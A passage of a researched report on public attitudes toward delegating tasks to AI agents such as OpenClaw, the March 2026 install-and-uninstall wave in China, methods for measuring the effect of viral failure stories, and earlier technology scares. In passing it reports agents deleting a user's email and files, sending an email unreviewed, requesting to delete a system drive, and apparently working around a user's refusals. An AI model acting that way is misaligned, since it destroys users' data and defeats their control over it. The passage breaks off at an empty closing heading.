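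Accenture and Ipsos both found 9% in different samples, which makes that figure more credible. Visa's figure is higher, at 27%, but it measures comfort. In the same survey, six in ten respondents said they would not let AI spend any amount without their approval.

When asked directly in surveys, most people say they want to approve an agent's actions. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* describes a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, commissioned by Sumsub, which sells identity checks. 77% preferred to give approval before an agent acts, and 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction manually. In December 2025, 68% of 1,287 US adults told YouGov that they would never trust AI to act for them without reviewing each action. Experienced developers approve almost every permission prompt, so these answers are better evidence that people want to be asked than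 that they would read each request before approving it.

Rules set in advance seem to reassure fewer people. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent paying by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. Digital Transactions' *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,080 UK adults, commissioned in June by the payments processor ACI Worldwide. In it, 43% trusted an agent to stay within a spending cap, but only 19% trusted it to follow their guidance on everyday purchases. The survey did not ask why, but respondents may have sensed the difference between an enforced limit and an instruction, which Yue learned from the incident with her inbox.

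People who run OpenClaw also think about limits, but they set them earlier. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses posts by users who described the risk as what the agent could access, and who limited that access when they installed it. One user ran it on a rented cloud server to keep it away from personal files. Almost no consumer surveys include questions about this kind of precaution.

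### Why the answers seem to conflict

In Accenture's survey, 74% of respondents said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9% would let one shop and pay alone. These answers are compatible because the first compares an agent with a friend, while the second is about what an agent may do unsupervised. A best friend may know nothing about the product, and few people would let even a friend spend their money without checking with them first.

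Loose wording raises the numbers further. According to MediaPost's *Study* (2026), the marketing agency Croud reported in August that 69% of Americans were "open to" AI purchasing for them. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* (2026), based on 2,299 US adults, has a similar headline, but the article describes people setting firm limits around money. EY's survey offered a middle option, which suggests who these people are. For household shopping, 19% preferred AI that acts by itself, 46% an assistant, and 36% no AI at all. Many of the 46% could truthfully say they were open to AI purchasing, as long as they made the final purchase themselves.

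Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, avoided a yes-or-no question. Between April and July, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person read about nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and imagined an AI system that could do the whole task. They then chose how much of it they would want the AI to do:

| Amount of the task | Share of answers |
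|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| All of it | 15.0% |

Respondents were most willing to hand over communication tasks, where 25.3% of answers were "all of it", and travel, where 21.1% were. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% wanted no AI involvement. Respondents were divided on personal finance, where 17.0% would hand over everything and 18.7% would hand over nothing. An average would hide this split, and a story about a drained bank account would probably affect the two groups differently.

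Trust was also linked to delegation in this study. After Wheeler and colleagues allowed for the other factors they measured, a one-point increase in trust on a five-point scale went with an increase of about half a point in how much of the task people wanted the AI to do. But people gave both answers in the same questionnaire, so the result does not show that raising trust would make them delegate more. People can also hand over a whole task and keep control of it. One participant wanted the AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming" any of them.

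Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement "bounded autonomy". But people explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of the usable comments. Some may have taken approval for granted because the question was how the AI should do the task. Even so, the gap from Blackbox's 77% is large. People say they want approval when a survey offers it as an option, but few bring it up themselves. Someone setting up an agent may not think of it either unless the software prompts them.

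### Hypothetical agents and other people's agents

Most respondents in these surveys had to imagine using an agent. Even people familiar with AI may have little experience with agents. For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), researchers recruited 20 students at Virginia Tech to try OpenClaw. All had used ChatGPT, and 12 had some experience with tools that act for a user, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable.

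People who use AI often are much more willing to let it act. In YouGov's June poll, 52% of those who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Wheeler and colleagues also found that people wanted to delegate more of a task if they had already used AI for it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who were never worried may be more likely to start using it. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a national average hides the difference between frequent users and people who never use AI.

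Decisions about a real agent also depend on details that a survey question leaves out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants' decisions about permissions depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Someone might let an agent delete files in a test folder but refuse the same command on a work laptop, and a question about whether they trust agents to delete files would miss this difference. The participants were professionals, and ordinary users may know less about which details matter.

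People may also support a technology they do not want for themselves. In April 2026, *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues) asked 200 US adults about 12 situations in which a chatbot or robot notices that someone needs help. In one, it raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. Participants rated how much they would seek out the service for themselves and how glad they would be that it existed for others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings for others were 0.20 higher on average, and they were higher in all 12 situations.

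Doubts about competence do not easily explain the gap, because Mathur and colleagues told participants to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human. Lack of need might explain it, since someone whose parents are in good health has little use for a fall alarm. None of these agents sent email or spent money, so the gap may be larger or smaller for agents that do. Still, a poll showing that people approve of agents being available is weak evidence of how many will install one, and a frightening story could discourage people from using an agent without making them oppose the technology.

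### Misbehaviour, privacy, cost and jobs

Polls about AI in general mix several worries, most of which have little to do with an agent's settings. In June, 52% of 3,488 US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, but fear of losing a job is no reason to stop an agent from deleting mail. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened after two years of improvement. The young adults whose attitudes worsened most had also become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and about how businesses use it, so that year's stories about agents may not be the cause.

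Fear of misbehaviour shows up more clearly in the surveys about payments. In the survey for ACI, 70% said a purchase without their permission would make them less willing to keep using an agent. Forrester lists four recurring concerns, the first three of which are about what the agent does: loss of control, errors and who pays for them, distrust of the agent's decisions, and data security and privacy.

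Crime and loss of privacy are separate fears, although surveys often group them together. When SEON asked about people's main concerns, 20% chose a scammer getting into the agent or their accounts, and 20% chose the agent sharing personal or financial information without permission. The second concern covers both privacy and overreach. Yue's story fits neither concern, because nobody broke in and nothing leaked.

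Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why not. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, and distrust of the answers' accuracy for 45%. But among the AI users in Wheeler and colleagues' study, privacy concern had no measurable link with delegation once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors. Privacy worries may already have lowered their trust, in which case the analysis would hide part of the effect. The result may also be another case of people worrying about their data but not acting on it.

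Cost can also lead people to drop an agent that never frightened them. Participants in that study were typically willing to pay about $5 a month to automate a task, and in about 30% of cases they would pay nothing. Those who expected to save money wanted to delegate more. If cancellations rise after a viral story, some may come from users who no longer think the subscription is worth the price.

### The question nobody seems to have asked

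The published results of these surveys don't show where people heard about the risks of agents, or whether a news story or post led them to restrict or avoid one. No other survey is known to have asked about this. Pew and YouGov may have unpublished answers, since Pew held back some questions and YouGov left 58 questions out of its April results.

Blackbox came closest to measuring how people react to stories about agents, by asking what they would do after an agent made a costly mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14% would stop using it. More than half (55%) would keep it for tasks that don't involve money, and 31% would carry on as before and treat the mistake as their own. If people react to stories in the same way, most will restrict an agent rather than uninstall it. But the question was hypothetical, and it was about the respondent's own loss, which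 probably matters more to them than a stranger's. The sample also seems to lean towards enthusiasts, since Blackbox classed only 24 of the 1,050 people as sceptics.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people form views of AI without much experience of it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), non-users tended to have negative opinions of generative AI, although most of them could not recall a good or bad experience with it. Their opinions must come partly from elsewhere, and viral stories are one possible source among many. Such stories can reach non-users through social media and video networks, which had become the most widely used way to get news according to Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026), based on almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

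A useful survey would first ask agent users to open their settings and report what the agent is allowed to do. It would then ask what they had changed, when and why. These questions would come before any mention of a viral story, because a reminder of Yue's inbox could prompt people to name it as their reason. People without an agent would need a separate question about what had put them off.

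## Do people change their settings after hearing a story?

In March 2026, some people in China paid to get rid of OpenClaw only days after others had queued to install it. This is the clearest case of ordinary users turning against an agent while alarming stories about it spread. But users were also facing government warnings, workplace bans, large bills and disappointment at the same time, and the reports don't include how many people uninstalled it.

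### From queues to paid removal

On a Friday early that month, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where company engineers installed OpenClaw for students, retirees and office workers (Gordon, 2026, *‘Raise a lobster’*). The title is the Chinese phrase for running the agent, whose logo is a red lobster. Freelancers charged about 500 yuan ($72) to install it in people's homes. One Beijing programmer's sideline grew within weeks to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*.

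Stories about deleted email were already circulating by then, but people kept installing the agent. Yue's post had appeared in late February, and City News Service's *AI agent tool goes viral in China*, a report on the installation boom, mentioned a user who had reportedly lost all their emails.

The mood then changed within days. According to KrASIA's *What is OpenClaw?*, people began to question how useful and secure OpenClaw was, two Chinese authorities issued risk alerts, and the workplace app DingTalk advised companies not to install it. Sellers who had advertised home installation started offering removal. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) dates the first reports of a 299-yuan ($44) removal service to 10 March. The next day, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies had been warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices.

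Probably on the same day, "the first batch of lobster users has begun uninstalling" became a trending topic. *Why AI Users Are Rushing to Uninstall OpenClaw*, an unsigned article, links the topic to posts about accidental email deletion and possible leaks. By 12 March, "uninstall OpenClaw" was trending on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, according to Cao and Jiang in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*. But a photograph published with Gordon's article shows people still queuing at Baidu's Beijing headquarters on 11 March to get OpenClaw.

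### Why people removed it

City News Service calls money the "primary driver" of the removals, because an agent can use hundreds of times as much paid computing as a chatbot. It gives no figures on users' reasons, and its main example involves both cost and security. A programmer in Shenzhen woke up to a 12,000-yuan bill three days after installing OpenClaw, because someone had stolen and misused his access key. He described this on social media, so his readers learned about both problems from the same story.

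Other users were disappointed. An administrator at a state-owned company told KrASIA that her copy had sat idle for the three days since a friend installed it, because she did not know what to use it for. Within two hours of a visit, one installer received a complaint that the agent was "stupid" and could not complete a simple search. Several of his clients had never asked about security, so fear may have had little to do with it if they later gave up on OpenClaw.

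Some people stopped using an agent after it caused them a loss. A Shanghai consultant named Luo asked QClaw, Tencent's tool for running OpenClaw through WeChat, to sort his files into two folders, but it permanently erased dozens of documents. "I will not let AI touch my work computer again," he told The Wire China. Others changed their minds more than once. Aggarwal, Tan and Mackey Frayer, in *In China, a rush to 'raise lobsters' quickly leads to second thoughts*, describe a user named Hu who uninstalled OpenClaw after a few days, then reinstalled it because developers were updating it so quickly.

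With good records, researchers could tell these causes apart, because each would produce a different pattern:

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Viral stories | People who saw the posts leave more often than similar users who did not, even if their bills are small |
| Government warnings | Removals rise after each alert, including among people who saw no story |
| Workplace bans | People remove the agent from work computers and keep it at home |
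| Bills | The heaviest users leave soon after the first large bill |
| Disappointment | People who hardly used the agent leave first |

The published reports rely on a handful of interviews. Timing does not help much in separating the effect of the posts from that of the official alerts, since they appeared within days of each other and the alerts may have been partly a response to users' complaints. Workplace bans are the easiest cause to exclude when judging the effect of stories, because an employee who removes OpenClaw on orders has not made a choice about its risks.

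### How many people left

The Shanghai seller whom Cao and Jiang mention had completed "more than 10" OpenClaw removals. ForkLog's *Paid Service for Removing OpenClaw Gains Popularity in China* cites their report but gives the figure as "dozens". Even if 100 sellers had each removed ten copies, the total would be 1,000, just over 1% of the 85,000 active copies that the security firm SecurityScorecard counted in China in mid-March.

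The number of removal listings is a poor measure of how many people uninstalled OpenClaw. Someone who already sells installation can add a removal listing in a minute, whether or not anyone buys it, and a search term can trend because people are curious about the craze. But many users would have removed the software themselves for free, and others just stopped using it, so the true number could be much higher than paid removals suggest.

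There is no sign that use collapsed in the following weeks. SecurityScorecard's mid-March count, which came after the first reports of paid removal, was well above its figure of 48,900 for the United States. For *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China*, a radio report on 7 April, Ruwitch (2026) visited a packed rooftop bar in Beijing where people had brought laptops to learn about OpenClaw. China's daily use of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure computing work, rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March. But that figure covers all kinds of AI, and none of these reports counts OpenClaw users in April or later.

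Some users may have switched products instead of giving up agents. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) says official warnings led many people to choose Chinese versions, which they saw as safer or easier to control, but it gives no numbers. Luo lost his documents while using one of those versions.

The Chinese case shows that some people abandon an agent soon after installing it, but it is weak evidence that viral stories were the reason, especially since the boom began after the most famous story had spread.

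### When the agent itself makes a mistake

Studies of individual users can separate causes better, but most examine how people react to an agent's behaviour, not to a story about someone else's agent. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about sharing data such as their address or bank details. For each item, they could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse it once or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it did not need.

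The share of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% when all the requested data was necessary and 25.6% when the requests included unnecessary data. Part of that increase may be due to the smaller number of faulty requests, which gave people fewer chances to choose "always". But this would not explain why the share who chose "never share" at least once also rose, from 68% to 78.8%.

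People became somewhat stricter only when they noticed that the assistant was asking for too much data. When they mistakenly thought the unnecessary data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues asked everyone about their privacy concerns beforehand and warned them that the assistant might request the wrong data, so participants were probably more alert than usual. The study does not show whether one faulty request made them stricter about later, reasonable ones. No participant lost any data or changed a setting on an agent they actually used.

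In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 Virginia Tech students watched a real agent, OpenClaw, work with made-up files and a test email account. They used it for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. After each task, they rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

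The email task produced the strongest reaction. The agent sent the message without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected to this in their comments. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for every other task. Most thought the email was adequate or good. The study's term for this reaction is "delegation regret", which means regretting an action you would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well.

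Quality may still have contributed, because the students rated the email task as less successful than the other four. The instructions also told them to have the agent draft *and send* the message. One student admitted asking it to send the email but still thought it should have paused for review, so in that case the agent had arguably not overreached.

Fifteen of the 20 students asked for a narrow restriction, better previews before the agent acts. None refused to use OpenClaw again, although nine said they would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. All were computer science undergraduates predicting their own behavior, so the results may not apply to a newcomer whose own email is at risk.

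Fifteen of them were worried about security and unintended actions before they started. Stories could have caused some of that worry, but the study does not report where it came from.

### Living through a failure or reading about one

Mittal and colleagues come closer to separating what people experience from what they hear about. Their survey used failure scenarios of about 150 words, roughly the length of a social media post. Participants also rated how willing they would be to delegate again after each failure and described how they would respond to it.

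People who had experienced a failure found it less serious than people who thought it plausible but had never had it happen. They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. Mittal and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Experienced users may also know how to repair the damage.

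One participant discarded everything the agent had changed, redid the work by hand and began checking every later change. Even so, this person called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while people who had experienced one more often proposed rewriting their instructions or checking the work themselves. Changing instructions was the most common long-term remedy overall, at 36%. A story might therefore make readers think of changing permissions more readily than a failure of their own would, though suggesting a change in a survey is much easier than making it.

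These differences do not prove that experience makes people more relaxed. A sample of frequent users would exclude anyone who stopped using agents after a serious failure, and the participants who had experienced a failure may have had a mild one. Every participant also read a scenario, so the survey cannot be used to compare reading one with reading nothing.

### One mention of "horror stories"

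The most direct evidence that stories influence users comes from a single person, P12, whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed. P12 recalled that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. They read each permission prompt, which they find exhausting. They also keep backups and prefer to delete things themselves when necessary.

Even P12's caution could have come from direct experience with agents rather than from stories. One agent had asked P12 for permission to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer. Another had carried on after P12 refused several of its requests, apparently by finding a way around the refusals.

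The follow-up survey results include no figure for the influence of stories, so they don't show what percentage of people would give P12's answer. The interviews were mainly about how people use agents and handle permission requests, so stories may have affected other interviewees even though the paper quotes none of them on the subject.

Familiarity appears as an influence much more often than stories do, and it makes people less careful. Of the practitioners who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about prompts over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

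### Experiments that come close

A direct test would have some people read about an agent's failure and others read something neutral, then let both groups choose an agent's permissions. Fennell and Wash ran similar experiments with stories, but about two-factor authentication.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured people's choices about AI after direct experience with it, rather than after hearing a story. In the experiment, 240 people made 7,200 decisions about whether to accept an AI's answer or rely on themselves. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control how accurate it was at checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images.

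People adjusted their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. For example, if the results should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 70%, they typically lowered it only to about 75%. These estimates strongly influenced whether people relied on the AI. They also partly carried over between tasks, so someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three or four points higher.

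If people learn about agents in the same way, a user whom a story has made too pessimistic might need many good sessions to regain confidence. Their caution could still fade quickly when nothing goes wrong, because a person can believe an agent is risky and still get tired of reading its prompts. The experiment dealt with wrong answers, though, which are easier to fix than deleted files.

Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. The effect was weaker when people judged human agents. A story about OpenClaw could therefore affect how people use a different agent, but the experiment measured moral judgments, not permission settings.

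### How to measure a story's effect

The simplest approach would be to compare users' settings in the month before a viral story with their settings in the month after. This comparison could be badly misleading if the mix of users also changes. Suppose an agent has 1,000 users, and 40% of them run it on full auto-approve. A viral story then leads another 1,000 people to install it. Newcomers are usually more cautious, and only 20% of them choose full auto-approve. The overall share on full auto-approve would fall from 40% to 30% even if no existing user changed their settings.

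| Users on full auto-approve | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |
| New users | None yet | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Everyone | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 620 of 2,000 (31%) |

Existing users have become slightly less careful, but the overall share falls by nine percentage points, as if the story had made people more careful. The Chinese boom shows that an agent can attract many newcomers while frightening stories about it are spreading. People who uninstall the agent can also distort the average.

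Researchers should follow the same people starting before the story spreads, and count uninstalling as an outcome instead of dropping those who leave. They should also record standing rules, refused prompts, stopped runs and how much people use the agent. If they track only the auto-approve setting, they will miss that someone who keeps full auto-approve but removes the agent's access to email has become more cautious.

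Following the same users is still not enough, because people tend to loosen their settings as they gain experience. A comparison with similar users who did not see the story can account for this:

effect of the story = change among people who saw it − change among people who did not

Suppose both groups start with 40% on full auto-approve. Three months later, the share is 39% among those who saw the story and 42% among the others. If the two groups would have changed in the same way without the story, it lowered the first group's use of full auto-approve by three points, even though that group's share fell by only one. That assumption is doubtful if people choose what they read, since those who follow AI news may also be more experienced or more worried.

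Random assignment would solve that problem. The maker of an agent could randomly choose some users to see a true account of a failure and others to see an unrelated news item of the same length. Changes to the product or new government warnings would then affect both groups equally. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference like the one above, the company would need about 4,200 people in each group. None of the studies of agent users described here recruited nearly that many, but a company with millions of users easily could.

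The test would need a failure that few people had heard of, because many users already know about Yue's inbox. It would also miss parts of how a viral story reaches people, such as seeing it repeatedly or hearing about it from friends. A third group could read the same account with instructions for a specific protection. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) suggests that the instructions could help. All ten people in its trial of a guided security check applied at least one recommended fix, and six applied them all, although they were taking part in a study and had been given the tool.

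The researchers should compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who uninstall the agent, and check their settings after a day, a month and three months. If the groups differ on the first day but no longer differ after a month, that would mean the story caused alarm without changing how people use the agent in the long run.

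## How earlier technology scares changed behaviour

Researchers have not yet tracked agent users' settings before and after a viral story, but they have measured what people did after several earlier scares. Travellers avoided planes, parents refused a vaccine and internet users changed their settings. Most of the data on agent use comes from software developers. The people in these earlier studies were members of the general public, so they are more like newcomers to agents than those developers are.

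### The cycle of technology panics

"Technology panic" usually means public alarm that goes beyond the evidence of harm. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses it more neutrally, for periods of widespread, intense worry about a technology. In Orben's account, the cycle has four stages. People start to worry about a technology that is spreading quickly, often because they connect it with some other change in society. Politicians respond to the worry and turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and then a newer technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

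Radio is one of Orben's main examples. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjusted children. His work helped bring in legal restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem. An American task force later called television violence a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

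These examples show that people have repeated the same worries, but they provide little evidence of what families did. Orben does not report how many parents got rid of a radio, for instance. The examples also concern children's leisure, where the feared harm was slow and hard to trace, whereas a user can usually find out whether an agent deleted a folder.

Calling a fear a panic can also suggest that it was wrong, but the cycle does not show that. By Orben's own account, these worries faded because people moved on to the next technology, not because evidence settled them, so they may have been justified. Orben thinks it is only a matter of time before harmful technologies arrive.

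Familiarity with a technology can calm people without giving them any evidence that it is safe. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a 2026 paper, suggests that some current concerns about AI may subside as earlier privacy fears about portable cameras did. If worry about agents fades in the same way, that will not show that Yue's readers were wrong to worry, since her agent did trash her mail.

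### The panic of 1938

Reports of panic can themselves be exaggerated. On 30 October 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins. The New York Times headline was "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact". The BBC article *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* cites the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who estimated that six million people heard the programme and that perhaps 1.2 million of them, only one in five, were frightened.

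The audience may have been smaller still. According to Snopes, a ratings service found only 2% of its respondents listening to Welles. CBS ran its own survey the next day, and Poynter quotes its executive Frank Stanton recalling that most people had not heard the programme and that those who heard it took it as a prank. That result suited CBS, but newspapers were competing with radio and had reason to report a panic. Socolow, in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*, accepts that callers jammed telephone lines in New York and a few other cities, but thinks the alarm was brief and far from nationwide. He also notes that Life magazine staged the famous photograph of a farmer with a gun.

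Reports that the public is panicking need their own evidence, as do reports that people in China were rushing to uninstall OpenClaw.

### Driving instead of flying

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people, including 256 on the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) tested whether the fear of flying that followed led to more road deaths. Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked at how far Americans drove.

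| Period | Change in driving on the year before, all roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

At first, the increase was largest on rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. Gigerenzer concludes that driving returned to normal after a year. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it compares driving with months when people were already driving unusually large amounts. Driving had stopped rising but may not have fallen back to normal.

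To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine a month for the slight rise in early 2001. The 12 months from October 2001 had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of people killed on the planes. Fatal crashes then returned to their earlier level.

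Other estimates differ, partly because researchers made different assumptions about how many road deaths a normal autumn would have had. Gigerenzer's method gives about 336 extra deaths for the last three months of 2001. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) puts the figure for the same three months at 1,018. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon adjusted for weather, road conditions and other factors. They estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total.

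The cause of these deaths is less certain than the rise itself. In the Michigan analysis, by Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, local roads accounted for 45% of the increase, and pedestrians and cyclists for a disproportionate share. On rural interstates, driving was 4% higher than expected but deaths were only 1% higher. Driving long distances instead of flying, such as from Boston to Chicago, should mostly add to deaths on interstates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes a study in which the rate of fatal crashes rose only in the Northeast, near the attacks. The researchers suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

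A more basic objection to Gigerenzer's earlier version of the argument, made in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, is that national totals cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Researchers would have to examine individual crashes to find that out. New airport security had also made flying less convenient, so some people may have driven to avoid queues. There is good evidence that Americans flew less and drove more, and some of them probably died as a result, but the evidence for the figure of 1,595 deaths is much weaker.

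Spain's experience suggests that how people respond to a scare depends partly on the alternatives available. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. Gigerenzer offers several possible reasons, including a weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

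### Refusing the MMR vaccine

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a study in The Lancet linking the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. The claim was false, and the UK's medical regulator later struck him off. England already kept records of how many children had received the vaccine by their second birthday. Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament, gives five years of these figures. Others come from press reports by Moss (2005), in *Take-up of MMR vaccine shows first rise in a decade*, in The Independent's *More children having MMR vaccine* and in This Is Lancashire.

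| Year | Two-year-olds with at least one dose | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 92% | Moss |
| 1997–98 | 90.8% | Hansard |
| 2001–02 | 84.1% | Hansard |
| 2003–04 | 79.9% | The Independent |
| 2009–10 | 88.2% | The Independent |
| 2013–14 | 92.7% | This Is Lancashire |

Between 1997–98 and 2003–04, the share of two-year-olds without the MMR vaccine rose from 9.2% to 20.1%. MMR coverage had slipped a little before the scare, but a general loss of interest in vaccination does not explain the fall. Coverage for diphtheria, tetanus, polio and whooping cough was still 93% to 94% in 2003–04, according to Community Care's *MMR coverage falls again*.

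Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2011), in *Anatomy of a health scare*, found that uptake of the MMR vaccine fell faster among more educated parents during the scare over its claimed link to autism. These parents had previously been more likely to vaccinate. They also cut back somewhat on other, uncontroversial vaccines. They may have heard the news sooner or felt more confident acting on it.

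Vaccination coverage took ten years to recover from its low point, and the effects on children's health outlasted the fear. England had 1,920 confirmed measles cases in 2012, mainly among teenagers. *Evaluating the impact of national and regional measles catch-up activity* (2024) identifies low uptake in the early 2000s as the likely cause. A parent who changed her mind in 2005 still had to go back for the missed dose before her child was protected. *Measles resurgence in England* (Hani, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) credits the health service's 2013 catch-up campaign for 10- to 16-year-olds with helping to halt the spread.

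The 1998 MMR scare does not fully explain later declines in vaccination. Uptake of all the routine childhood vaccines has fallen slowly over the past decade, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Parents urged to vaccinate children at the right time to protect them* (2026). The UK lost its measles elimination status again in January 2026. UK Parliament's *No time to lose to reverse the decline in childhood vaccination rates* (2026) lists several causes, including inflexible booking and overstretched clinics, and reports that most parents still trust vaccines.

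### Leaving Facebook and avoiding Wikipedia pages

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. About two months later, Pew Research Center asked American adults on Facebook what they had done in the previous year. Of these users, 54% had adjusted their privacy settings, 42% had stopped checking Facebook for several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. At least one of the three applied to 74% of them.

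Those large shares do not measure the effect of the scandal, because most of the year in question came before the story broke and Pew had no earlier survey with the same questions. People also take breaks from Facebook because it bores them or wastes their time, and someone who deletes the app can still use the website. Facebook reported about 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada both before and after the scandal. Many people may have adjusted a setting and kept using Facebook, which a count of users would not show.

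Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used traffic records, rather than people's memories, to study how Wikipedia reading changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. The paper covered 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. Views fell suddenly after the disclosures, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the method. Traffic to these pages had been rising before June 2013, and afterwards it declined until the data ended in August 2014. Comparison groups of other articles did not show the same pattern.

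This design is stronger than a single survey because it has a long record from before the event and a comparison. But page views don't identify readers, so some of the fall could reflect fading interest in terrorism, and readers who stayed away may have found the same information elsewhere. The readers in Penney's study had few easy ways to protect themselves. They could use software that hid their identity, but avoiding the page was much simpler. This resembles the avoidance that Witte's model predicts when people see a threat and no workable response.

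### Strangers in Zoom meetings

Zoom had about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices. Strangers began breaking into classes and meetings to shout abuse or show pornography. Stories of this "Zoombombing" spread quickly, and on 30 March the FBI advised hosts to require a password, use a waiting room (where the host admits each person) and limit who could share a screen.

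From 5 April Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for free accounts and individual paying customers. This protected these hosts whether or not they had heard of the intrusions. It is hard to tell how many had already changed their settings themselves. Some organisations banned Zoom, including New York City's schools for about a month, but daily participants reached 300 million in April.

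The new settings did not stop every kind of intrusion. *A First Look at Zoombombing* (Ling, Balcı and colleagues, 2021) studied posts on Twitter and 4chan that invited strangers to disrupt meetings. Passwords do little to prevent this kind of disruption, because most of the invitations came from insiders, such as students who posted their own class's link and password.

### How the cases compare

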